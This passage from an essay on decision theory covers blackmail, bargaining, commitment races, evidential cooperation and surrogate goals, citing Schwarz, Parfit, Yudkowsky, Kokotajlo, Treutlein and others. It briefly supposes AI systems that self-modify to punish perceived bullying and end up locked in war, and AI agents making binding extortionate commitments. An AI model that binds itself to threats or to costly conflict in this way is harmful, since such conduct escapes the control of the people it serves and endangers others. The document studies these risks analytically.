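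| Threatener | Chance that he threatens a payer | Chance that he threatens a refuser | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 100% | 0.01% | $1,000 | $100 |
| Mass mailer | 100% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Committed threatener | 100% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Refusing is the better policy only against the reader, because the other two would threaten the agent whatever her policy. An updateless agent who knew she was dealing with either of them would therefore pay, as a causal decision theorist would. She should pay a mass mailer even if he wrote to only one person in fifty, because payers and refusers would be equally likely to be threatened.

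A mass mailer may still care how many people refuse. Suppose it costs him $10 to carry out a threat and he demands $1,000. He makes a profit as long as more than about 1 percent of the people he writes to pay, so one more refusal won't stop him. If the agent thinks that nearly everyone on his list reasons as she does, she can treat her decision as settling theirs too, but their joint refusal would make his threats unprofitable only if they made up about 99 percent of the list.

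A committed threatener, by contrast, knows exactly whom he is threatening and may know that she intends to refuse. If he bound himself for reasons that had nothing to do with her, she can't influence him and should pay. But he may have bound himself because he expected her to give in to committed threateners. In that case her policy of paying them led him to threaten her, and he is really a reader who predicted how she responds to committed threateners specifically.

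So she can't safely adopt the policy "refuse readers and pay everyone else" unless she can tell the two groups apart. A reader who knew of this policy would try to look committed, or would actually commit himself.

### After the threat has arrived

The critics' main objection concerns people who would refuse to pay but are threatened anyway. In Schwarz's example, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and is considering blackmailing him. If Donald exposes her, they both suffer. Schwarz then supposes that the blackmailer wants just $1, once, and that the secret would ruin the victim. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. In his words, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," so it is irrelevant that someone who would refuse to pay would probably have escaped blackmail.

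Schwarz adds the condition that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a refuser can end up in this position. He also makes the victim certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing can't build a useful reputation. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

The blackmailer's small demand makes refusing look foolish, but it also makes functional decision theory less likely to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the theory recommends refusing a $1 demand only if he misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million. A blackmailer who misjudged one in 100,000 would be extremely reliable by ordinary standards, but a functional decision theorist would still pay him. The two theories disagree only if the blackmailer is more reliable than almost any judge of character could be.

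Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives an example with higher stakes. Tom has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and tells his neighbour Joe that he will blow them both up unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe complies. Afterwards Joe takes a pill that makes him someone who ignores threats at any cost, and everyone can see this too. Tom leaves him alone until one day a mental glitch leads him to threaten Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and both die.

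Chappell thinks Joe was right to take the pill and wrong to ignore the threat. The story adapts one that Parfit used against Gauthier's view that it is rational to act on a disposition that was worth acquiring. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people on a desert island, one of whom regularly threatens to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The victim frees himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up over a coconut.

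Gauthier once accepted that the victim should keep the coconut and die. His later rule, that one should stick to a plan only if one is better off than if one had never adopted it, seems to let the victim hand it over. Parfit therefore changes the story so that becoming a threat-ignorer has already saved the man's life once, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man is still better off than if he had never changed, so the later rule requires him to keep the coconut and die within sight of his rescuers. In mechanical blackmail the same rule errs in the other direction. Someone who has received the letter would have done better without a policy of refusing, so the rule lets her pay. The blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter. The rule therefore gives poor protection against threats, although it looked like a reasonable compromise for *Bomb*.

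Defenders of refusal can weigh the risk of death against the burden of shining shoes. If shining Tom's shoes costs Joe the equivalent of $10 a day, thirty years of it would cost about $110,000. If Joe values his life at $10 million, ignoring threats is a good policy only if the chance that Tom ever slips is below about 1.1 percent. Above that threshold, a functional decision theorist would shine the shoes. Below it, Joe has taken a risk of death that many people would accept for thirty years of freedom, and he was unlucky.

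They can also ask what Joe should have done instead. He wants to ignore threats in general but give in if Tom actually makes one. Tom can see what Joe is like, so this is the same as giving in. A commenter on Chappell's essay, who defended standard game theory, observed that people in such stories want others to *believe* that they will act irrationally, and that they have to actually be disposed to do so only because the other player can't be fooled. This is correct, and it means that Joe can't benefit from the policy that would suit him best.

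As with *Bomb*, this doesn't show that Joe should still ignore the threat once Tom has made it, and a critic can object more strongly than Schwarz or Chappell do. Suppose that one blackmailer in 2,000 is a mass mailer and the rest are perfect readers who threaten everyone who would pay. An agent who would refuse has a 0.05 percent chance of receiving a letter, so a policy of refusing costs her $500 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. She adopts the policy of refusing, and then a letter arrives. No reader would have sent it to her, so she can be certain it comes from a mass mailer, whom refusing does not deter. But both kinds of blackmailer send the same letter, so her policy can't treat them differently, and she refuses and loses $1,000,000.

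An updateless agent accepts this because any exception for letters that reach her would bring letters from all the readers too. I find this much harder to accept than leaving the thousand dollars, though the reasoning is the same. The agent with the full box gives up a small part of a fortune that, on the functional view, she has because of her own restraint, while the agent with the letter gives up a fortune to uphold a policy that she knows has failed in her case. Someone could consistently feel that the argument from policies outweighs $1,000 but is too uncertain to outweigh a ruined life.

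Schwarz thinks people can deter blackmail without any such argument. If Donald is so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer, Stormy, than submit, refusing is his best act even by causal standards, and a blackmailer who knows him will stay away. Schelling observed that dogs, small children, fanatics and martyrs are immune to threats. Parfit describes a man who, when a robber threatens his children, takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that the robber can see that threats are useless. These methods deter people who can tell how their target will respond, but not someone who mails the same threat to everyone. If Donald is threatened anyway, he can at least take consolation in refusing, because he prefers ruin to submission, whereas the functional decision theorist who has received the letter cares only about the money.

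### The threatener can reason in the same way

So far, the target has chosen a policy and the threatener has responded to it. *The Blackmail Equation*, which presents a model by Yudkowsky, reverses these roles. A baron and a countess have had an affair. If the baron reveals the affair, each loses 100. If the countess pays him to keep quiet, she loses 10 and he gains 10.

The baron considers each way he might respond to her choice and works out what she would do if she took his response as fixed:

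- If he would keep quiet whatever she did, she doesn't pay, and both get 0.
- If he would reveal the affair only if she paid, she doesn't pay, and both get 0.
- If he would reveal it whatever she did, she doesn't pay, and both lose 100.
- If he would keep quiet when she paid and reveal the affair when she didn't, she pays, and he gains 10.

He picks the last of these. He expects never to reveal the affair, so it doesn't matter that doing so would ruin him. He could even threaten to burn down his palace and boil himself in tar, as long as she believed him.

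In this model the baron has what Yudkowsky calls a *superior epistemic vantage*. He considers how the countess would respond to each of his policies, while she treats his policy as a fact she can't influence. They can't both hold this position at once. According to the essay, the predictor in Newcomb's problem also holds this position, because it fixes a rule for filling the box and the agent then chooses in light of that rule.

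The countess in mechanical blackmail would have the opposite advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer acts only if he expects payment, so his conduct depends on her policy and she is free to choose the policy that suits her. Their agent defeats the blackmailer largely because the story makes him the one who adapts. If neither story settles who adapts, the two players face this choice of policies, with the baron's payoff first:

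| | Countess refuses every threat | Countess pays if he threatens her |
|---|---|---|
| Baron threatens only if he expects her to pay | 0, 0 | 10, −10 |
| Baron threatens her whatever he expects, and carries it out | −100, −100 | 10, −10 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the countess refuses every threat and the baron makes none. In the other, the baron would threaten her no matter what he expected her to do, and she pays.

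The countess can argue for the first as a functional decision theorist does. If her procedure yields "refuse", an accurate baron will have foreseen it and kept quiet, so she should refuse even when she is holding his letter. But the baron can argue that if *his* procedure yields "threaten her anyway", an accurate countess will have foreseen it and adopted a policy of giving in. So he should threaten her even when he can see that she intends to refuse, and ruin them both if she does. Each is prepared to do something costly, after seeing what the other has done, because the other's conduct supposedly depended on it. This reasoning supports Tom's setting off the bomb as much as it supports Joe's ignoring the threat.

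The payoffs don't favour either side. The countess loses 10 if she gives in and 100 if she refuses and the baron doesn't back down, so refusing is worthwhile only if she is more than 90 percent sure that it would make him back down. If the baron threatens a woman who would otherwise refuse, he gains 10 if his firmness makes her give in and loses 100 if it doesn't, so the threat is worthwhile only if he is about 91 percent sure that she would give in. Both could be that confident, but at least one of them would be wrong.

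In a similar example from Schelling, a gunman with six bullets holds up twenty men. They can overpower him without loss if they visibly commit to doing so and promise to spare his life. He can deter them by visibly committing to shoot no matter what they threaten. Schelling argues that whoever commits first wins such contests.

Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* argued about whether that answer works for players who predict each other. One asked why the countess shouldn't already have committed to ignoring blackmail. Another replied that whoever commits first wins, because a countess who learns that the baron is already committed gains nothing by committing too. A third objected that an agent's source code settles from the start what it will do in every situation, so neither player's commitment comes first. If so, the countess wouldn't have to commit before the baron, but only be an agent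 who acts as if she had, and the same would be true of him.

One commenter suggested an exception under which the countess would give in only to people who would threaten even a committed refuser, and only if nobody had made them that way to exploit the exception. She could then pay such people without encouraging others to become like them. This is a sensible way to treat a mass mailer, if she can find out enough about his history. It does little to resolve her standoff with the baron, because he can adopt a matching rule and back down only to people who refuse for reasons unrelated to defeating threats like his.

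The transparent-box problem can't settle the matter either. The agent there has a reason to adapt her policy to the predictor's rule because that rule is fixed by stipulation, and the predictor doesn't care whether she takes the thousand. The baron does care what the countess does, and he wants her to treat his rule as fixed too. Accepting the argument for leaving the thousand gives the countess a reason to refuse if his policy depends on hers, and a reason to pay if it doesn't, but it doesn't establish which of them should yield.

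## Bargaining when both sides try to influence each other

The baron and the countess each want the other to treat their policy as fixed. Two people can be in the same position without anyone making a threat, for example if the hitchhiker and her driver have to agree on a fare. Any fare between the $100 the trip costs him and the $1,000,000 survival is worth to her leaves both better off than if he drives on without her.

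If the hitchhiker is willing to pay any amount and the driver can tell, he will charge her nearly everything she gains from the rescue. She would do better to refuse to pay more than $1,000, since a driver who adapts to her policy will take $1,000 over nothing. But the driver would likewise benefit from refusing to rescue anyone who won't pay $900,000, since a hitchhiker who adapts to his policy will agree to the price. If both adopt these policies, she dies and he earns nothing.

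*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes bargaining problems from the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection and need only a way to reach it, which a pair of conditional programs can supply. In a bargaining problem, many agreements are better for both sides than none, but each side prefers a different one. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that wherever they settle, at least one side would have accepted less, and the other knows it.

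### A game of chicken

The simplest version is the game of chicken, in which each player either concedes or insists. The player's own payoff comes first:

| | Other concedes | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player concedes | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Player insists | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that the other player concedes with probability *p*, whatever she does. Her expected payoff is 3*p* if she insists and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) if she concedes, so she should insist if *p* is above one half.

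Now suppose he may predict her policy and respond to it. If she would concede whatever he does, he insists and she gets 1. If she would insist whatever he does, he gives way with some probability *q*, so she gets 3*q* on average. Insisting is now the better policy for her whenever *q* is above one third. The hope of influencing him has made insisting attractive at lower odds of his giving way.

He can reason the same way about her. If each of them puts *q* at one half, each values firmness at 1.5 and concession at 1, so they both insist and get nothing. Insisting was reasonable given what each believed. The essay on confusions uses this kind of case to argue against the idea that very intelligent agents would never fight because fighting is wasteful. A fight always leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but they learn this afterwards, and beforehand the risk may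 have looked worth taking.

Acausal influence can also favour conceding. If the other player is her psychological twin, he does whatever she does, so conceding is worth 2 and insisting is worth nothing. Suppose she thinks he mirrors her with probability *m* and otherwise makes his best reply to her policy. Insisting is then worth 3(1 − *m*) and conceding 2*m* + (1 − *m*), so she should insist if *m* is below one half. She therefore has to know whether he will copy her or give way to her, not just that his choice depends on hers. A functional decision theorist has no special method for finding this out.

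Players can end up in this kind of conflict without predicting each other. Schelling imagines a culture in which a final offer made under oath cannot be changed, so whoever makes one first wins. If the two sides bargain by letter and the oath binds from the moment of signing, their letters can cross in the post and commit them to incompatible prices. The advantage then goes to someone known to be unable to receive mail, because no letter can deter him from signing his own.

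Real commitments are usually less binding than oaths. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models two players who simultaneously announce what share of a pie they want. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each player can stick to their demand or accept the other's offer, with a penalty that grows with the amount they give up. Suppose the penalty equals that amount. If both demand 60 percent, a player who backs down gets 40 percent, loses 20 to the penalty and is left with the equivalent of 20. If her opponent had demanded 80 percent, backing down would bring her 20 and lose her 40, so she would stick to her demand. A larger demand by one player thus strengthens the other's commitment.

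When both players stick, they make new demands in the next round, though waiting makes the pie worth less to them. Dutta proves that in every equilibrium of the kind he studies, they eventually divide the whole pie, and the delay has an upper limit. This is fairly reassuring about wage talks or house sales. But the proof assumes that players have correct expectations about each other's strategies and get another round if the first one fails, and the players in the chicken example have neither.

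### Commitment races

A player who can predict the other can learn of his commitment by thinking about him, without receiving a message. Once she knows of it, she may have to give way. She therefore has a reason to commit before she thinks about him very hard, and he has the same reason to commit before he thinks about her. Kokotajlo (2019) named this situation a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*.

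His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice created their options. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. Among them, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the others do.

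An agent is "first" here if she commits before she finds out what the others have committed to. She can be first even if she works slowly or lives a thousand years later, as long as she fixes her policy before she considers theirs. The letter-writer who can't receive mail gets the same advantage by not thinking.

These agents would gain as a group from learning more about the world and each other before they commit, but each agent gains by committing sooner, when she knows less. Kokotajlo expects them to balance the two motives but still commit much earlier than would otherwise be wise, and so make mistakes that a little more thought would have prevented.

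He gives the example of two artificial intelligences that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, and the other any demand above the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can differ a good deal. Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose two players can share $100 and get nothing without a deal, but the second has no use for more than $50. If gains are measured in dollars, Nash's solution gives each player $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $67 and the second about $33, which is two-thirds of the most each could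 have hoped for.

| Standard | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $66.67 | $33.33 |

If the first player insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second on the Nash share, their demands add up to $116.67. Each sees the other as a bully and sincerely believes they are asking for no more than their own fair share. If they hold the opposite standards, their demands add up to only $83.33 and don't conflict. So a difference of principle leads to conflict only when each side holds the principle that favours it.

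Kokotajlo argues that brutal threats and costly fights, which are fairly rare among people, may not stay rare, because a machine could bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its code, and could more easily prove that it had done so. He is not certain that the problem is a big one. He recalls resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself at the time.

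*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the same worry. AI agents may have little reason to trust one another, and the ability to make binding commitments is a natural remedy. But this ability would also help extortionists, since ransomware victims are more likely to pay a hacker who can guarantee to restore their data. It could also lead to races or open conflict between parties whose commitments clash.

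### Choosing a policy from prior beliefs

An updateless agent might seem to have no need to race to commit, because she can wait and then do whatever she would have wanted to commit to. The essay on confusions agrees that this protects her from one kind of mistake. If she would have made a clumsy commitment only because she hadn't thought of a fairer division, she can still think of one later and act on it.

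It doesn't protect her from the chicken game. The policy she would have wanted to commit to depends on her *prior*, meaning her earlier beliefs. Suppose her prior allows for adaptable opponents, who predict her policy and choose their best reply, and stubborn ones, who insist whatever she does. The probability *q* is now her prior for meeting an adaptable opponent. A policy of insisting is worth 3*q*, and a policy of conceding is worth 1 against either kind. A policy of insisting unless her opponent turns out to be stubborn is also worth 1, because an adaptable opponent would foresee it and make himself stubborn.

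What happens when two updateless players meet then depends on what each believed at the start:

| First player's prior | Second player's prior | What they do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% adaptable | 30% adaptable | First insists, second concedes | 3, 1 |
| 30% adaptable | 30% adaptable | Both concede | 2, 2 |
| 50% adaptable | 50% adaptable | Both insist | 0, 0 |

In the last row, each player can see that the other is stubborn, and either could still get 1 by conceding. A causal or evidential decision theorist would concede. The updateless players don't, just as the agent who refuses blackmail still refuses when she knows the letter came from a mass mailer. Choosing from prior beliefs can therefore turn a poor result into the worst one. A player who is known to update avoids the worst result, but she gives up her bargaining power and gets only 1 against anyone willing to exploit her.

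Two players with identical priors could avoid the outcome in the last row if they also reasoned identically and knew it, because each would then expect the other to make the same choice. Players with different histories have less reason to expect this. An agent who has mostly met pushovers will start from a different *q* than one who has mostly met fanatics, and neither can safely correct her estimate by studying her opponent, because she may learn that she ought to give way.

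A player can't protect her bargaining power by learning everything about the other player and then deciding which facts to act on. If that decision depends on what she has learned about him, he can influence it by being stubborn, and she loses her bargaining power. If it doesn't, she is still choosing from her prior. She can also learn something dangerous without watching him, because working out what someone in his position would probably do is already a rough way of predicting him.

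More intelligence doesn't obviously solve this. A machine that keeps improving at Go will eventually beat a given human, but it won't get any closer to beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves just as fast. Bargaining may be more like playing against the copy, since better reasoners find better ways to reach agreement and also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

The essay on confusions traces the problem to an incentive that updatelessness doesn't remove. Each player wants the other's demand to depend on hers, but doesn't want her own to depend on his. If two updateless players both keep their demands independent, they are back in a simultaneous game of chicken, where each has a reason to insist if she thinks, given her prior, that the other will probably swerve. A player who commits to a fair demand is still at risk, because she can't be very confident that the other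 will adapt to it. She didn't adapt to him, for fear that he would exploit her, and he may have reasoned the same way.

The incentive survives even when the players can read each other's minds completely. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

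| Slot they agree on | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Each person submits a program that reads the other's code before it picks a slot. Suppose each expects the other's program to ask for its owner's favourite slot but to back down if it meets code that always picks the rival slot. Such a program would be a shrewd choice, because it exploits programs that give in and avoids clashing with stubborn ones. The best reply to it is stubborn code, which always picks its owner's favourite. Both people therefore submit stubborn code, and the meeting never takes place, because they had to guess what the other would submit even though their programs could read each other perfectly. If the other program might instead be stubborn, stubborn code is worth 3*q*, against 1 for code that always accepts the other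 person's slot, which is the same comparison as in chicken.

### Whether learning can harm an updateless agent

Defenders of updateless theories think this picture wrongly portrays their agent as afraid to think. If her earlier self would have wanted her to ignore a rival's ultimatum, she can read it and still ignore it. She therefore never has to pay for a blindfold, as the evidential decision theorist does in front of the open boxes, or rush to commit before an ultimatum arrives. Learning can hurt her only if someone punishes her for learning itself, which would usually hurt the punisher too.

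They add that a commitment race happens only if some player gives way to whoever looks committed. If a player responds to an unfair demand in a way that leaves the other side no better off than if it had made a fair one, the other side gains nothing from the unfair demand, however early it commits. Kokotajlo's consequentialists race because they do give way. On this view, agents who deserve to be called rational would have noticed the problem, just as they would have noticed that two of them need not defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

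The first part of the reply is right, and it answers the cruder versions of the worry. An updateless agent can look at anything without expecting to lose by it, but that expectation is based on her prior. The player in the last row of the table learned that her opponent was stubborn and responded exactly as her earlier self would have wished. She got nothing because she had settled in advance which facts could change her behaviour, and her prior was a poor guide to the opponent she faced.

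The second part depends on the other side's beliefs, because refusing unfair demands removes the reason to make them only if the other side expects the refusal. A rival may have fixed his demand in the belief that most people give in, and may have avoided checking whether she does because he too was afraid of losing bargaining power. He will regret the demand when they meet, but by then both will be bound. Clashes can also happen when both sides refuse unfair demands, as the two machines with different standards of fairness show. The reply does establish that agents who refuse unfair demands would have far fewer reasons to race to commit first than Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards. The number of clashes that remain would depend on the priors and standards of fairness these agents start with, and no theorem guarantees that these will agree.

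### Whether there is time to think

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepted that players should commit before they look at each other's commitments, but argued that they don't need to hurry ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). A player only has to commit before she simulates her opponent closely enough to read his commitment, and before her own reasoning becomes too complex for him to simulate. Neither deadline has to come soon, and until then she can think about bargaining in general for as long as she likes.

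The essay also objects that chicken leaves out intermediate demands. Players who divide a pie can ask for any share, so each can ask for roughly half without seeing what the other has asked for. If their demands overlap slightly, they need a rule that punishes greed without destroying the whole pie. In the essay's example, both players demand 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point her own share falls below 51. Each cut to one player's share makes her cut the other's further, until both are left with 47 percent.

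Without the second punishment, players would only remove the excess, and someone could demand 70 percent at no risk. He would get it from anyone who asked for 30, and otherwise end up with the same 49 percent as a modest player.

The rule is mild only when the overlap is small. If both players demand 50 + *e* percent, each gets 50 − 3*e* percent. Two demands of 60 percent leave each player with 20 percent, and two demands of about 67 percent leave both with nothing. The essay assumes that superintelligent players can guess each other's demands closely, which removes much of the disagreement over fairness from the problem.

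Its author soon had doubts, and in a note of 13 April gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working. The worry was that a player might accidentally imagine her opponent accurately while still making up her mind. Three days later, another note reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an opponent has turned himself into the equivalent of a rock with an ultimatum attached. Punishing a rock seems pointless, so a player might make an exception like the one suggested for the countess, and yield to rocks that became rocks without knowing she would yield. But if every player reasons like this, becoming a rock in ignorance is the winning strategy, and the race starts again.

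A reader argued that refusing a rock's offer makes sense because it punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If most rocks were once greedy bargainers, people will come to suspect all rocks, and becoming one will stop working. The author conceded that this might be the better argument, but noted that it requires the refusal to influence a decision made by someone who couldn't predict that refusal in any detail. Perhaps even simple minds can anticipate the simple rules from which a complicated mind is built. Without some link like this, the refusal punishes a choice it could not have prevented. The author still thought that the graded punishments would keep a small overlap from ending in disaster, which is a much more modest claim than the one in the title.

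### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

In all of these cases, someone is trying to get the better of someone else. A bargaining problem arises even without that motive in a proposal called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The universe may be so large that it contains many distant civilisations, some of whose members reason much as we do but have different goals. We can never affect them or hear from them. But if we give some weight to their goals in our part of the universe, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours in theirs, and everyone may be better off. This is a large-scale version of the twins' prisoner's dilemma, and it appeals to evidential decision theorists for the same reason that cooperating with a twin does.

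Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, asks what exactly the cooperators should do. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, in places that can't affect each other. Both of them care about what happens in both places. Every unit either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so *s* units spent on them in one place are worth √(2*s*) to him. He therefore gains more from the first unit Alice spends on his goals than he loses by giving up the last unit he spends on them himself.

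| | Alice spends on Bob's goals | Bob spends on his own goals | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| All the gains go to Alice | 1.25 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| Nash solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| All the gains go to Bob | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |

Every arrangement between the second row and the last is better for both players than no cooperation, but no one of them is better for both than any other. Even if Alice and Bob are certain that their choices are correlated, they may not know which arrangement to carry out. Treutlein proves that, under fairly general conditions, the result is efficient only if all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals.

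In this example the mismatch wastes very little. If Alice acts on the second row and Bob on the last, she ends up with 11.25 and he with 3.82, so both still gain. If they had split the same total spending on Bob's goals equally between the two places, he would have had 3.87 and she would have been no worse off. The loss is small because they can cooperate by degrees and neither punishes the other for falling short, two advantages that players in Chicken lack.

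Players could avoid bargaining by putting everyone's goals on a common scale and maximising the total, but this can leave a player worse off than if she had never joined. Treutlein gives an example in which the scale equalises the variance of the players' payoffs. One player can give up 1 to provide the other with 3, and the other has nothing useful to offer in return. The total is highest if the first player makes the sacrifice, but she would lose by it, so she has no reason to take part. A bargaining solution avoids this problem if it guarantees everyone at least what they would get without a deal.

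Treutlein favours Nash's solution, partly because the cooperators can't communicate. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's only if he is likely to arrive at the same answer, so they should look for one that stands out. Nash's solution follows from a few plausible axioms, and Google Scholar searches returned more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Treutlein allows that Nash's fame and the earlier publication of his solution may explain some of this difference, and the counts only cover the work of economists on Earth. Treutlein also proves that Nash's solution is a dependency equilibrium when gains are measured from what the players would get by each pursuing their own goals, but so are many other divisions.

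Before applying Nash's solution, the players need to agree on what would happen without a deal. Someone who would have behaved more harshly in that case can claim a larger share, which could bring back the threats the scheme was supposed to exclude. The players also need to address the possibility that a subgroup may do better by cooperating only among themselves, which Nash's solution doesn't always prevent when there are more than two players. The gains from a deal depend on each side's estimate of how common the other is. In one of Treutlein's models with diminishing returns, they shrink roughly with the square of that estimate, so halving it leaves about a quarter of the gains.

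Alice also cannot first work out what her choice is evidence of and then choose. To know what Bob does if she picks Nash's solution, she has to predict how a similar but not identical reasoner would divide the gains, while he tries to predict the same about her. Treutlein notes that her inference may depend on how she has committed herself to respond to him. She could decide to cooperate only on terms that favour her, hoping that reasoners like Bob will have foreseen this and adjusted, and he could decide the same.

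## Ways to limit the damage from incompatible demands

None of the theories of choice discussed so far prevents bargainers from making incompatible demands. But bargainers can try to limit the damage when their demands conflict, provided they don't reward whoever asked for too much.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A proposer who knows that she accepts anything will offer her almost nothing. If she rejects everything below $5, a proposer who knows this will offer $5. But a proposer who sincerely thinks he deserves $6 will offer her $4, and both will get nothing.

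Yudkowsky's rule, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates for $10, lies between these extremes. The responder decides what would be fair, here $5 each. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. His expected winnings are slightly below 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he would have done better to offer an even split. In general, if a fair split would give him *F* and he tries to keep a larger amount *k*, she accepts with probability just under *F*/*k*.

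| Offer to her | He keeps | She accepts just under | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | Always accepts | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 83% of the time | Just under $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% of the time | Just under $5 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% of the time | Just under $5 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% of the time | Just under $5 | $0.56 |

People already do something similar. According to LessWrong's *Ultimatum Game*, experimental subjects almost always accept $5 and reject lower offers with increasing probability.

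Suppose the proposer found the $10 and thinks this entitles him to $6. The deal fails one time in six, which wastes $1.67 on average. If the responder always rejected such offers, both players would lose the whole $10. The waste grows with the disagreement. If he thinks he deserves $8, the deal fails three times in eight. She could lower her idea of a fair share when deals keep failing, but proposers could then push it down by offering less.

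The formula also works for a greedy responder. If she insists that her fair share is $8, she accepts an even split just under two times in five, and a proposer who believes her does best to offer $8. He may respond with his own rule, such as offering $8 only rarely, and then they must again settle which of them should adapt. She also has to know what the deal is worth to him. If the $6 he keeps is worth $8 to him, an acceptance rate of 5/6 gives him an average of $6.67, so he gains by making the unfair offer.

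*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* discusses a related scheme of Yudkowsky's for cases in which both sides make demands. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing $100. Ana thinks she should get $60, and Ben thinks they should get $50 each. Each writes a list of acceptable outcomes, starting with the split they think is fair. Each further entry gives the writer $2 less and the other person $1 less than the entry before it. Ana's second entry is therefore $58 for her and $39 for Ben, and Ben's is $49 for Ana and $48 for him. The only outcome on both lists gives Ana $40 and Ben $30.

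This wastes $30, but it is better than getting nothing. Neither has gained by being stubborn, since Ana would have had $50 by accepting Ben's standard, and Ben would have had $40 by accepting hers. Lists that punish the other person less waste less. If each further entry costs the writer $11 and the other person $1, the lists meet at $49 for Ana and $39 for Ben.

The probabilistic rule extends to threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out. The baron who blackmails the countess gains 10 if she pays and loses 100 if he reveals their affair. If she pays with a probability just under 10/11, his expected gain is just under zero, so he has no reason to threaten her. If he threatens her anyway, she loses about 18 on average, compared with 10 if she always paid and 100 if she always refused. In general, she should pay with a probability just under *c*/(*c* + *g*), where *g* is what the threatener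 gains if she pays and *c* is what he loses by carrying out the threat.

Against the mechanical blackmailer, who demands $1,000 and would lose $1,000,000 by carrying out his threat, this rule means paying about 99.9 percent of the time. A letter then costs her about $2,000 on average. But a mass mailer who can carry out his threat for $10 profits unless she refuses about 99 percent of the time. If the damage to her is $1,000,000, his letter costs her about $990,000 on average. The rule is therefore cheap only when the threatener has a lot to lose.

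A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* notes that a threatener can send a delegate who won't back down instead of committing himself. The person threatened should then set her odds of giving in by what the sender stands to gain and lose. The commenter also says the rule doesn't apply to rent, since a landlord evicts people who don't pay in order to let the room to someone else.

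Randomizing works only if the other side knows her odds but not the result of the draw. A proposer who could foresee the draw would offer $4 whenever she was going to accept it and $5 otherwise, keeping about $5.83 on average. A blackmailer who could foresee it would threaten her only when she was going to pay. Against someone who can foresee the draw, she does better to refuse every time.

A responder who can publish her rule in advance and cannot break it doesn't need acausal reasoning. But if she hasn't bound herself, the $4 offer has already been made when she makes the draw, and rejecting it only costs her money. Causal and evidential decision theorists would accept it. An updateless agent would sometimes reject it, for the same reason that such an agent leaves the thousand dollars in the transparent box. Either way, the rule has no effect on a proposer who fixed his offer without considering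 the rule.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Bargainers often can't agree on one in advance because they disagree about what would happen without it. Two drivers in a game of chicken who each expect the other to swerve will both turn down a proposal to toss a coin to decide who swerves. A *safe* Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off however they would have bargained, so they don't have to agree first on what would have happened.

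One way to get such an improvement is to give a representative a *surrogate goal*, something harmless to care about that threats can target instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob has delegated some decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has made his agent as averse to Alice burning $100 as it is to her spending it on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

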